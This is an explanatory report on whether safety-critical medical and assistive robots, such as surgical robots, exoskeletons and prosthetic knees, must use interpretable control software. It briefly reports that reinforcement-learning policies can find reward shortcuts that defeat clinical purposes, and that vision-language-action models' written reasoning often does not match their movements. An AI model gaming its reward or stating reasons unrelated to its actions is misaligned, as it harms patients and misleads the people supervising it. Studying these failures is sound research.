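# Interpretability requirements for safety-critical medical and assistive robots

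## Medical and assistive robots and how they are controlled

Medical and assistive robots are software-controlled machines that cut, move or support the human body. They include surgical robots, exoskeletons, powered artificial legs, machines for physical therapy after a stroke or spinal injury, and robotic arms that fetch things for people who cannot use their own arms. Engineers call these systems safety-critical because a failure can injure or kill someone. For most of the field's history, people wrote the robots' control rules by hand, using equations and measurements. Developers now increasingly let software learn the job from data, and the resulting programs can be too large for anyone to follow their inner steps. Some people argue that a robot acting on a body must be interpretable, meaning that competent people can understand how it works, while others argue that thorough testing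 and hard limits on its movements are enough.

### The machines

The most widely used surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive. The surgeon makes every gesture at a console, and the system transmits the gestures to robotic arms docked at the patient. According to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, the robot cannot act without that human input. The software can scale large hand movements down to small tool movements and filter out tremor, but the intended movement is always the surgeon's own. This arrangement is teleoperation. Console and patient usually share a room, though in telesurgery the surgeon is often hundreds of miles away, as Kelly (2026) reports in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*

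Bone-cutting robots do more of the work themselves. Think Surgical's TSolution One uses software to plan a hip or knee operation around the patient's anatomy, then mills the bone by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a review of devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, reports that the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool during the milling. Bone suits this approach because it is rigid. Once the team has matched the scan to the bone on the table (registration), each point on the scan continues to correspond to the same point on the bone. Soft tissue shifts and deforms as soon as an instrument touches it, so the match may not hold.

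Other robots attach to the user's body or wheelchair. The ReWalk exoskeleton, a motorised frame for the legs of people with a spinal cord injury, starts a step when the wearer leans forward, then moves the hips and knees through a preset pattern. Össur's Power Knee replaces the knee of someone with an above-knee amputation, and its motor can help the wearer stand up from a chair. The Lokomat, a rehabilitation robot, holds a patient in a harness above a treadmill and moves the legs through a walking motion for far longer than a therapist could by hand. Kinova's Jaco is an assistive arm that mounts on a powered wheelchair. The arm has at least six joints but a joystick has only two or three axes, so the user has to keep switching control modes to reach for a cup. Much research on assistive arms tries to remove the need for this switching by having software guess what the user is reaching for.

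### One turn of the control cycle

A robot's controller, such as the one in a powered prosthetic knee, is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. It repeats a cycle of sensing, estimating, planning and commanding.

Sensors in the leg first measure the angle of the knee, how fast it is bending, the load passing through the shin, and the tilt of the limb. From these the controller estimates things that no sensor measures directly, such as whether the foot is on the ground, how far through the stride the wearer is, and whether a stair is coming. It then plans what the joint should do. One common scheme makes the motor imitate a spring with a damper:

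$$\tau = k(\theta_0 - \theta) - b\,\omega$$

Here $\tau$ is the turning force at the knee, $\theta$ the measured angle, $\omega$ the speed of bending, $\theta_0$ the angle toward which the spring pulls, $k$ its stiffness and $b$ the damping. If $k$ is 2 newton-metres per degree, a knee that is momentarily still and 10 degrees from $\theta_0$ gets a turning force of 20 newton-metres. Finally, the motor electronics convert the calculated value into an electric current, the knee moves a little, and the cycle repeats.

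When the estimate changes from "foot on the ground" to "leg swinging", the controller switches to different values of $k$, $b$ and $\theta_0$. If the estimate is wrong, the controller correctly computes a force for the wrong situation. For example, the knee can go slack while the wearer's weight is still on it.

The steps run at different speeds. As rough orders of magnitude, motor electronics correct the current thousands of times a second, the loop that sets joint forces runs several hundred to a thousand times a second, and the estimate of what the wearer is doing may refresh only tens of times a second. Cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 images a second, which limits how fast anything that relies on vision can respond. Planning frequency varies most. A bone-milling robot may compute its path once, before the operation, whereas a walking device has to revise its plan at every step. The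 surgeon directs a teleoperated robot by hand, so its software has little to estimate or plan.

### Where learned software enters

Products use learned models mainly for the estimation step. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, by the FDA official Heather Agler (2026), describes the Maestro, a surgical assistant robot from Moon Surgical that uses machine learning to recognise instruments in the camera image and then moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument centred. A cataract robot from Horizon Surgical goes further. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes how its model identifies the tissues inside the eye from live images to guide the robotic arms.

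Research systems also learn the planning step. A controller or planner learned from data is called a policy, and it maps what the robot senses to what it does. A single policy can do both estimation and planning, taking in camera images and outputting tool movements, which a conventional motor loop then carries out.

Most current policies are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using examples, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Engineers do not choose the individual numbers, and a single number seldom means anything by itself.

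In imitation learning, a robot learns from recordings of a person doing the task. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* gives the example of a robot learning from a physiotherapist how to guide a patient through repetitive exercises. The known weakness is drift, in which a small error puts the robot in a position the expert was never in. The robot has no example to copy there, so its next error is likely to be larger.

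Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The designer defines a reward, which scores each outcome, and training adjusts the policy to score higher. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) give the main argument for using it in surgery, which is that conventional control methods struggle with soft tissue, while a policy learned this way needs no explicit model of how the tissue deforms. They also note a persistent weakness, that a policy can find a shortcut that earns the reward but defeats the clinical purpose.

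Robots cannot safely learn by trial and error on patients, so they do so in simulation, where a policy can fail thousands of times without harming anyone. Developers often vary the simulated textures, lighting and stiffness at random so that the policy does not depend on one simulated environment. How well the skill carries over to a physical robot is uncertain. Shahid and colleagues found only seven studies that had tested the same skill both ways. Success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower, which is too wide a range to infer real performance from a simulated score.

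### Levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed the scale that most of the later literature uses or adapts. They took the idea of graded automation from self-driving cars.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Teleoperated surgical robot |
| 1: robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control while the robot guides or steadies | Surgical robot with "virtual fixtures", software boundaries that constrain the tool; leg device with balance control |
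| 2: task autonomy | The human starts a task and monitors it; the robot performs it | Suturing along a line that the surgeon has indicated |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the human selects or approves one | Powered prosthetic leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts by itself |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | No device; the proposed analogy is a trainee surgeon working under a senior one |
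| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs an entire procedure with no human | None; "science fiction" in 2017 |

The scale is not exact. The leg classed as Level 3 fits that level's definition awkwardly, because its wearer walks without approving a strategy. Later authors also disagree about where familiar machines belong. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at Level 1. Lee and colleagues put robotic bone milling at Level 3 because the software generates the plan. In *Surgery 4.0*, the surgeons Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put it at Level 4 because the machine, not the hand, removes the tissue. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* classifies dental robots that drill the jaw to a preoperative plan as Level 2.

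Much of the disagreement arises because a single number is used to cover several questions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission that separates them: who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it, and who monitors the result. Describing the TSolution One this way is more useful than giving it any of the grades. The robot generates the options, the surgeon selects one, the robot executes it, and both monitor the result.

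A robot's level of autonomy also doesn't show whether its software learned its behaviour. Gumbs and colleagues observe that a cardiac pacemaker works at Level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. But it can do this with programmed rules that an engineer can write out in full. The Maestro's camera control, by contrast, uses a learned model but has very little to decide. Autonomy and opacity often increase together in research robots, but a requirement aimed at one will not necessarily cover the other.

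### Why errors are dangerous

Medical and assistive robots touch people or work inside them with enough force to harm them. A motor that can lift an adult out of a chair can also injure a joint.

An autonomous device may also carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, which Agler lists among the risks of such devices. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something unexpected. In that time, a controller running at 1,000 cycles a second issues 250 commands, and a tool moving at 20 millimetres a second travels 5 millimetres, more than the width of many blood vessels. A slower risk on the same list is that users who interact less with a device may lose track of what it and the patient are doing. Both risks weaken the most common safeguard, human supervision, in the robots that do the most by themselves.

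Patients often cannot notice or signal that a robot is harming them. Someone under general anaesthetic does not flinch or cry out. A person with a complete spinal cord injury may not feel a motor forcing the knee past its range, and someone who has had a stroke may be unable to say stop. Switching the robot off is not always safe, because an exoskeleton that loses power in mid-step can drop its wearer.

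### Clinical practice in late 2026

Surgical robots are in routine use, and surgeons control most of them directly by hand. Intuitive (2026) reported 11,710 installed da Vinci systems on 30 June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. Surgeons performed more than 10,000 procedures a day on the company's systems in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026). Competitors are entering the market. Surgeons first used Medtronic's Hugo commercially in the United States early in 2026, for a prostate removal, according to Clarke's *Hugo robot-assisted surgery system launches on US market* (2026).

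In the best count by level, Lee and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots with FDA clearance and placed 42 (86%) at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The Level 2 robots include the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. The Level 3 robots are the TSolution One, a prostate biopsy robot and a hair transplant robot. Level 1 on this scale also covers robots that guide or constrain a surgeon's movements, so the 86% does not measure teleoperation alone. The figure also counts products rather than operations, so a robot found in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one found in a handful. Teleoperation very probably accounts for most robotic operations, and Gumbs and colleagues say that it dominates robotic surgery in general.

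Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions. The makers of three more advertised such features on their websites, but the FDA summaries did not mention them. The features in the submissions helped with registration, camera movement and measurement, and none decided where to cut. The review stops at December 2023, and the total has grown since; RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports more than 50 authorised robotic systems. The FDA has begun to prepare for more autonomy, with draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*) and a public workshop in December.

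Research is well ahead of this. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of learned surgical control published up to March 2026, in which robots retract tissue, suction blood, cut, and steer guidewires. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, and the review found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning operating autonomously in a living person. SRT-H, a system trained by imitation learning, succeeded on all eight gallbladders it operated on outside the body, according to MedicalBrief. The humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in 2026 were teleoperated by surgeons, needed occasional recalibration and were slower than standard surgical robots, and their developers think clinical use is years away, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

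Research on safety has lagged behind research on skill. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies that Shahid and colleagues examined reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification (a mathematical proof that software stays within stated bounds) or an evaluation designed around regulators' requirements.

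## What interpretability means for a robot

AI researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. According to *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, many of them use the word interchangeably with "explainability". In robotics, people also call a robot understandable when they can guess where its arm will go next. A robot whose decisions nobody understands could therefore meet a requirement that defines interpretability too loosely.

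### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) divides interpretability methods into model-based and post-hoc. Model-based methods build a model that people can understand from the start, usually by keeping it simple, which sometimes makes it less accurate. Post-hoc methods extract information about what a finished model has learned. They don't change the model's accuracy, but they add a second source of error, since the extracted account may be wrong about the model. Murdoch and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as how well an interpretation captures what the model learned.

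Some researchers use "interpretable" both for models that people can understand directly and for methods that explain an opaque model's output. Others reserve it for the first kind. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, for example, defines a model as interpretable to the extent that a person can directly understand how its inputs lead to its outputs, with no extra explanatory mechanism. The narrower usage suits a requirement better, because under the broad one a developer could make any opaque model comply by attaching an explanation tool. In this report, an interpretable model is therefore one whose own parts and steps a competent person can follow and use to predict its output. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards.

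Suppose a network in a surgical robot labels part of the camera image as a blood vessel. A common post-hoc method colours the pixels that most affected the label. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that such a map shows which inputs mattered but not how the model used them. The deeper problem they describe is that a post-hoc explanation can fit every decision examined so far and still fail on the next one, and in general the only way to find where it fails is to keep testing new cases. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead.

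Models can meet the narrow definition in more than one way. Murdoch and colleagues call a model simulatable if a person can work through its entire decision process in their head for any input. Their example is a list of seven if-then rules, derived from the records of 12,586 patients, that estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. A model is modular if a person can interpret a meaningful part of it separately, as with a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia that was fitted to 14,199 patients and 46 measurements. Its developers could examine the part that dealt with asthma without holding the whole model in mind, and they found that it mistakenly treated asthma as protective. Asthma is dangerous for these patients, but they had survived more often because hospitals treated them aggressively.

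### Transparency, predictability, verifiability and traceability

A wheelchair-mounted arm that fetches objects might use a neural network to turn camera images directly into arm movements. The arm can have each of the following properties even if the network is opaque.

In regulation, transparency usually means disclosure by the maker. The maker of the arm could publish the code, the training data and every number in the network. Sheh and Monteath concede that a printout of all the weights and activations is, strictly speaking, a true account of how a network reached its output. But for anything beyond trivial problems, no one can understand it. People who study human-robot interaction use the word differently. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) calls a system transparent if it gives the people dealing with it enough information about its internal state to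 accomplish their objectives. By that definition, a small light pointing at the object the arm is about to grasp may make the arm more transparent than publishing its weights would.

Predictability and legibility are properties of the movement. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that the two differ and can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In their model the observer expects efficient movement, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. A simplified version, with path length as the cost and all goals equally likely beforehand, is

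$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) = \frac{e^{-d_G}}{\sum_{G'} e^{-d_{G'}}}$$

where $d_G$ is the detour the hand will have made if it now goes straight to goal $G$, compared with going straight there from the start.

Suppose a cup and a pill bottle stand 40 centimetres in front of the hand, the cup 10 centimetres to the right of centre and the bottle 10 centimetres to the left, with detours measured in centimetres. If the hand heads straight for the cup, the observer gives the cup a probability of 82% after 10 centimetres. If it sets off at 45 degrees to the right instead, the probability at the same point is 98%, but the detour adds about 1.8 centimetres. The second movement is more legible and less predictable. In tests with novices, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, found that some unpredictability often helps to convey the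 goal, but too much confuses people and makes them less confident about what the robot is doing.

A user can predict a robot arm's movements or recognize its goal without understanding its network. If the arm has gone straight to the cup a hundred times, the user will expect it to do so again, and may be right. But this expectation is based on habit, so it is least reliable in situations the user hasn't seen before. A legible arm's motion can also make it obvious that it is reaching for the pill bottle when the user wanted the cup, without revealing why.

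Verifiability concerns what an engineer can prove. If a few lines of code after the network cap the commanded hand speed at 20 centimetres a second, the engineer can prove that no faster command reaches the motors, whatever the network outputs. The proof does not show whether the arm will reach for the right object.

Traceability concerns what someone can reconstruct later. Suppose the arm knocks over a hot drink. If it stored its images, joint readings, commands and software version, an investigator can feed the same images into the same network and reproduce the commands. The investigator can also edit the images, for instance by removing a reflection, and check whether the movement changes. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) class such "what if" questions as the most demanding that people ask robots. With a good log,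 an investigator can answer them even for an opaque network, but each rerun answers only one question about one moment. Recordings are also bulky. Walker developed methods to summarise them, and in user studies the summaries helped people find and diagnose failures. The two robots involved ran on finite state machines, which consist of named steps and rules for moving between them. This probably made summarising easier, since a network that goes straight from images to movement has no named steps to organise a summary around.

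### Who needs to understand what, and when

One of Murdoch and colleagues' three tests of an interpretation is whether it is relevant to a particular audience. The audiences around a medical robot differ mostly in how much time they have.

| Person | When | Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Months before release | Where will it fail? | A general account of the policy that extends to untested situations |
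| Surgeon | Within seconds, during the operation | What will it do next, and should I stop it? | The next planned movement, on a screen or evident from the motion |
| Wearer | At every step | Will it hold me? | Consistent behaviour, learned by feel |
| Investigator | Months after an accident | What caused this, and will it recur? | A complete log and a true account of how the command arose |

Ward similarly argues in *Interpretability requirements* that developers mainly need to understand a model's overall logic, while end users need explanations of individual decisions. The point about end users fits a diagnostic program better than an artificial leg. Someone walking downstairs needs the knee to stiffen the same way on every stair, and has no use for an explanation of why it just stiffened. For the wearer, predictability mostly replaces the explanations Ward describes. The clinician who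 adjusts the leg is what Walker calls an adapter, someone who makes lasting changes to a robot's behaviour, and has to know what each setting does.

Sheh and Monteath argue that the audience also determines how accurate an explanation must be. When a service robot surprises its user, they think a plausible explanation that the user will accept may be better than the accurate one. Investigators need an explanation drawn from the actual decision process, and they need to know how training produced that process to tell where else the same mistake will happen. The leniency toward users is poorly suited to surgery, because a surgeon deciding whether to stop a robot is also a user, and a plausible but false explanation could lead to the wrong decision.

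The surgeon's and wearer's rows in the table leave out the motor commands because no one can follow them as they happen. A knee controller that runs 500 times a second issues 1.8 million commands in an hour of walking. People can understand the controller beforehand by learning the rule that generates its commands, or afterwards by reading the log. While it runs, they can only follow something slower, such as the phase of the stride or the next movement of a surgical tool. A designer who wants a surgeon to supervise a robot therefore has to build in something slow enough to watch that corresponds to what the fast control loop is doing.

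### Three hard cases

The spring-and-damper controller for a prosthetic knee is simulatable because an engineer can work out its torque at any angle and speed from three tuned numbers: stiffness, damping and rest angle. For example, if the spring alone would give 20 newton-metres and the knee is moving toward its rest angle at 50 degrees a second, a damping of 0.1 newton-metres per degree per second reduces the torque by 5 newton-metres, to 15.

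But the three numbers are rarely the whole controller. If the knee uses a different set for each of five phases of the stride in each of four activities, it holds 60 numbers, plus the rules for switching between sets. A reader also cannot tell from the formula why the stiffness is 2 and not 3. A prosthetist may have tried several values while the wearer walked and kept the one that felt best. Sheh and Monteath distinguish between explaining how a model uses its inputs and explaining how the model came about, and the knee is easy to explain only in the first sense. The controller would be harder to call interpretable if a neural network picked the three numbers afresh at every step. The formula would still be easy to follow, but the important decision, which numbers to use, would be made inside the network.

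A musculoskeletal model relates muscle activity to forces and movement through equations for bones, joints and muscles. A model with 40 muscles and five parameters for each has 200 parameters, too many for anyone to simulate in their head. But the model is modular, and each parameter has a name and a unit, so an expert can check one muscle at a time. For example, a muscle that pulls with 1,000 newtons at 4 centimetres from the centre of the knee should produce 40 newton-metres. Checking only a joint's total turning force is not enough, because the total is a sum over several muscles and can be right even if the model makes one muscle too strong and its neighbour too weak. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes when the data change slightly. By that standard, a musculoskeletal model is interpretable for a biomechanist with a computer if its parameters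 stay roughly the same when someone refits it to new measurements, though for the person wearing the device it is no more interpretable than a neural network.

Some vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, first generate a short text about the scene and the plan. The text looks like an explanation anyone can read, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasoning can improve performance without reflecting how the model arrived at its action. Testing whether the words cause the movement requires changing the words and checking whether the movement follows. If "keep lane" is changed to "turn right", the car should turn right, and the camera image should have no other route by which to restore the original action. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's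 written plan and the physical outcome of its actions the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a very wide gap between stated intention and movement in DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm handling household objects. Most of the model's texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved the stated way 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and moved no more than 2 millimetres in the remaining 76.1%. In some of those remaining cases the hand may still have been on its way, since the measurement covered only the next ten steps. A substitution test gives stronger evidence of the gap. The model completed 86% of 100 trials with its own text, 91% when the researchers reversed the stated action, 90% when they replaced the text with gibberish and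 91% when they deleted it. None of the differences from 86% was statistically significant. Deleting the text changed about a fifth of the gripper commands, so the words had some effect on movement, but that effect had little to do with their meaning.

Karnik and colleagues got a different result with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. When they steered its text toward correct descriptions of the road, its collision rate on 300 difficult simulated clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Foutter and colleagues, however, compared two versions of a model from the same family on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the planned path even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The two findings are compatible if the text is one of several influences on the driving.

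Each robot needs its own test of whether the network's words describe its decisions, including SRT-H, the gallbladder surgery robot, which describes its steps in words. Until that test is done, the text should be trusted no more than a post-hoc explanation, even though the model produces it before the robot moves.

### Measuring whether people understand a robot

If understanding a model means being able to predict its output, researchers can measure understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot that talks with two people at once and chooses whom to address and what kind of remark to make. One version of its network made the choice in a single step, while the other made it in stages, such as deciding whether to start a topic or respond, and whether to address one person or the group. The researchers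 fitted a decision tree to each version and turned the tree's path into an explanation, so both sets of explanations were post-hoc.

Twenty people recruited online watched video clips that stopped just before the robot spoke, and predicted what it would do. Four clips came with a staged or single-step explanation in which the answer was masked, and four came with none. Neither kind of explanation made their predictions more accurate. When participants saw the two kinds side by side, they chose the staged one in 45 of 80 judgements and the single-step one in 23, and in the other 12 they accepted both or neither. People can therefore prefer an explanation that doesn't help them predict. The null result on prediction is weaker evidence than the preference result, because each person saw only two clips per type of explanation and the robot could often have made several equally reasonable remarks.

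Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested three ways of teaching people to predict a robot's behaviour. Thirty-nine people watched demonstrations by two simulated robots, a taxi and a skateboarder, that moved around a grid, and then predicted their routes in new layouts. During the lessons, one group only practised predicting, a second also explained its reasoning, and a third corrected wrong examples. The teaching method made no significant difference, either immediately or among the 30 people who returned about a day later, but groups of 12 to 14 were too small to reveal anything other than a large difference. The type of robot mattered more, as participants did much better at first with the taxi, whose penalties and rewards were easier to tell apart. Both robots followed short, explicit scoring rules, which suggests that people can struggle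 to predict a robot that follows even a simple rule when the rule's terms nearly balance.

Researchers have also studied how people interpret a robot's track record. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants consider whether they would want a robot arm to pour corn from a bowl into a pan in their home. They learn that the robot estimates it will succeed eight times in ten, that it might spill the corn on the floor, and that it succeeded at a similar task in three of five tries. Figures like these can help someone decide when to rely on a robot, but they don't show how it chooses its movements.

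## The argument for requiring interpretable robots

The usual case for interpretable medical robots is about safety. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Hospitals may use a safety-critical robot on patients only if responsible people can foresee its failures, notice them in time and trace them afterwards.
2. People can do this only if they understand how the robot decides.
3. Interpretable design gives them that understanding, and post-hoc explanation does not.
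4. Interpretable design does not cost patients more in performance than it gains them in safety.

Therefore, safety-critical medical robots must be interpretable.

Premises 1 to 3 already exclude opaque robots. Premise 4 is included to meet an obvious objection to premise 1, that a rule requiring foresight would be hard to defend if interpretable robots injured many more patients than opaque ones. The argument also has a gap, because premise 3 rules out only post-hoc explanation as a source of understanding, and the conclusion follows only if there is no other source. An investigator with a good log can learn something about an opaque network by rerunning it on altered images.

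In *Which AI for robotics?*, eleven roboticists (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) come close to endorsing the first two premises. They write that no regulator would approve robots for safety-critical work unless people can predict their behaviour, and that developers must be able to explain and correct failures. They think deep learning without an explicit model does not currently allow this. Their prediction about regulators is too strong for medical software in general, since the FDA has cleared many devices that use opaque models. But those devices mostly inform a clinician, who then decides what to do.

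### Two versions in the literature

Rudin's main argument supports premise 3. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that imitates the opaque one. It cannot match the original in every case, because then nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees with the opaque model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know whether a given case is one of them. Even close agreement does not show that the two models work the same way. Rudin's examples are mostly programs that score people, such as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In the data that Rudin discusses, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation could imitate COMPAS well with a rule about race even if COMPAS does not use race.

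Rudin also defends premise 4, calling it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. In data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team made significant gains by interpreting its models and correcting the data. Both examples use tables of meaningful quantities, the kind of data for which Rudin makes the claim most firmly. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, though some interpretability may be possible there without loss of accuracy. The examples are therefore weak evidence about a surgical robot that works from camera images, but a prosthetic knee with a handful of sensors is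 much closer to them.

Rudin's proposed rule is weaker than the conclusion of the numbered argument. It would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. An opaque policy for holding tissue aside would be allowed if it outperformed every interpretable alternative. A still milder proposal would let makers sell opaque models but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

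Rudin also uses "interpretable" broadly, for any model whose form makes it useful to someone or consistent with domain knowledge, including physical constraints. In this sense, a neural network for a prosthetic knee becomes somewhat interpretable if its designers force it to give more support as the load rises. The constraint rules out one kind of failure but leaves the network's steps as hard to follow as before. The argument's conclusion follows only if "interpretable" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4. However, premise 3 is easiest to defend for models that a person can actually follow, and premise 4 for lightly constrained networks, which give up little performance.

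In *Design for Interpretability* (2021), a short statement of principles that reports no experiment, Fiazza and Fiorini argue that certifiers of surgical robots should examine how a robot makes decisions. They reason that a Level 4 robot is in effect practising medicine, and that limits on force or temperature do not show whether it chooses well. To make its decisions certifiable, they would exclude black-box methods from the finished robot. Developers could still use opaque components temporarily while building it, and could keep neural networks that only combine functions people can interpret. Certifiers would also check that people know in advance which behaviour the robot will fall back on for any given error, and that a method based on models or medical knowledge independently checks whatever the robot concludes from data.

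One proposal specifies the boundary between surgeon and robot as an assume-guarantee contract, a software engineering term for an agreement that lists what each component relies on and what it guarantees in return. For example, the contract for a robot that holds tissue aside might assume that the surgeon has marked the large vessels and keeps the camera lens clean. In return, it might guarantee that the gripper stays 5 millimetres from every marked vessel and pulls with no more than 2 newtons. The surgeon must meet the assumptions and step in if the gripper breaks a guarantee. Developers and certifiers are responsible for whether the robot chose the best place to grip, because surgeons often lack the data to judge. If the patient is injured, the log should show whether the surgeon broke an assumption or the robot broke a guarantee.

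A contract of this kind covers only behaviour, so an opaque network behind hard limits on distance and force could satisfy it. Fiazza and Fiorini therefore need a separate reason to make the robot's internal workings interpretable, and they argue that doing so helps developers fix errors. If developers cannot trace an error to the decision that caused it, they can only compensate for some of its effects, and the cause stays in the system.

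### Does safety require understanding?

Premise 2 is least convincing about noticing failures in time. Fiazza and Fiorini themselves say that people cannot watch a procedure attentively for hours unless they are actively involved, and propose that the robot monitor itself and alert the surgeon when something may be going wrong. A monitor can compare expected and measured force without anyone understanding the network that chose the movement. Tracing a failure depends partly on good logs, although fixing the cause may take more. Premise 2 is most convincing about foreseeing failures, where the alternative is to test the robot and assume that future patients will resemble the test cases.

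Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend over time. They identify the philosopher Alex John London as a figurehead of those who put accuracy first. London argued in 2019 that opaque decisions are already routine in medicine. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials justified such treatments better than theories did. Theory has also done harm, as when surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. They gave it up only after trials showed otherwise. London concludes that medicine should limit opaque systems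 to the tasks on which they have been tested, but should not require that anyone be able to explain them.

London thinks explanation is useful in some fields. Structural engineers, for example, understand loads and materials well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. London contrasts this with medicine, where knowledge of causes is patchy. Medical robots involve both well-understood and poorly understood processes. Engineers understand the forces in a prosthetic knee well, because these depend on levers, masses and contact with the ground. They are much less certain how inflamed tissue will tear when a gripper pulls on it. London's argument therefore supports an opaque policy for handling soft tissue more than it supports an opaque knee controller.

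One reply to the comparison with drugs is that a drug stays the same while software changes. A lithium tablet contains the same substance as the tablets in the original trials, whereas an update can change every number in a neural network. A manufacturer can make the comparison fair again by freezing the software and testing each new version, though this is expensive. Freezing the software isn't an option for a robot that has to keep learning while in use. Billard and colleagues ask how anyone could test such a robot without knowing in advance which situations it will meet or what it will learn from them.

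The other main reply is that a robot encounters situations no trial covered. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Doctors also give drugs to patients unlike those in the trials, so robots differ from drugs in degree. The difference can be large, because a robot's own small errors can lead it into situations its training did not cover.

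Blackman and Veerapen doubt that this calls for explainability. They say a doctor can compare the patient with the people in the training data, which requires knowing how developers built the system but not how it reasons. They also point out that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. Their solution works better for diagnosis than for surgery, because developers can list the ages and ethnicities in a data set but not every way that scar tissue might tear.

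An interpretable controller helps people predict a robot's commands in untested situations. For example, if a robotic knee uses a spring-and-damper formula, an engineer who knows the formula can calculate the torque the knee will produce in a stumble that no one has tried. The engineer can't tell from the formula alone whether the wearer will fall, because that also depends on the wearer's muscles and reflexes.

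Understanding a model can also reveal faults that tests miss because the test data share them with the training data. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and had no medical content. The network will still score well if the test images carry the same label. London responds to a similar example, the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, by saying that the model was right about its data. The mistake, London says, would be to use it for a different question, such as who can safely go without aggressive care. This is a fair point when people can restrict how a prediction is used. But a surgical robot cannot always stay within the conditions it was tested in, because bleeding can change the scene before anyone decides whether the tests still apply.

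### Reliability as a substitute for understanding

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a philosophical account of why tests might be enough. In their view, which they call computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program calculates chemotherapy doses reliably, staff are justified in believing the next dose it gives, even if none of them can follow the calculation. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources:

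- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of how they built it.
- **Track record:** earlier uses of the methods succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the program and its results.

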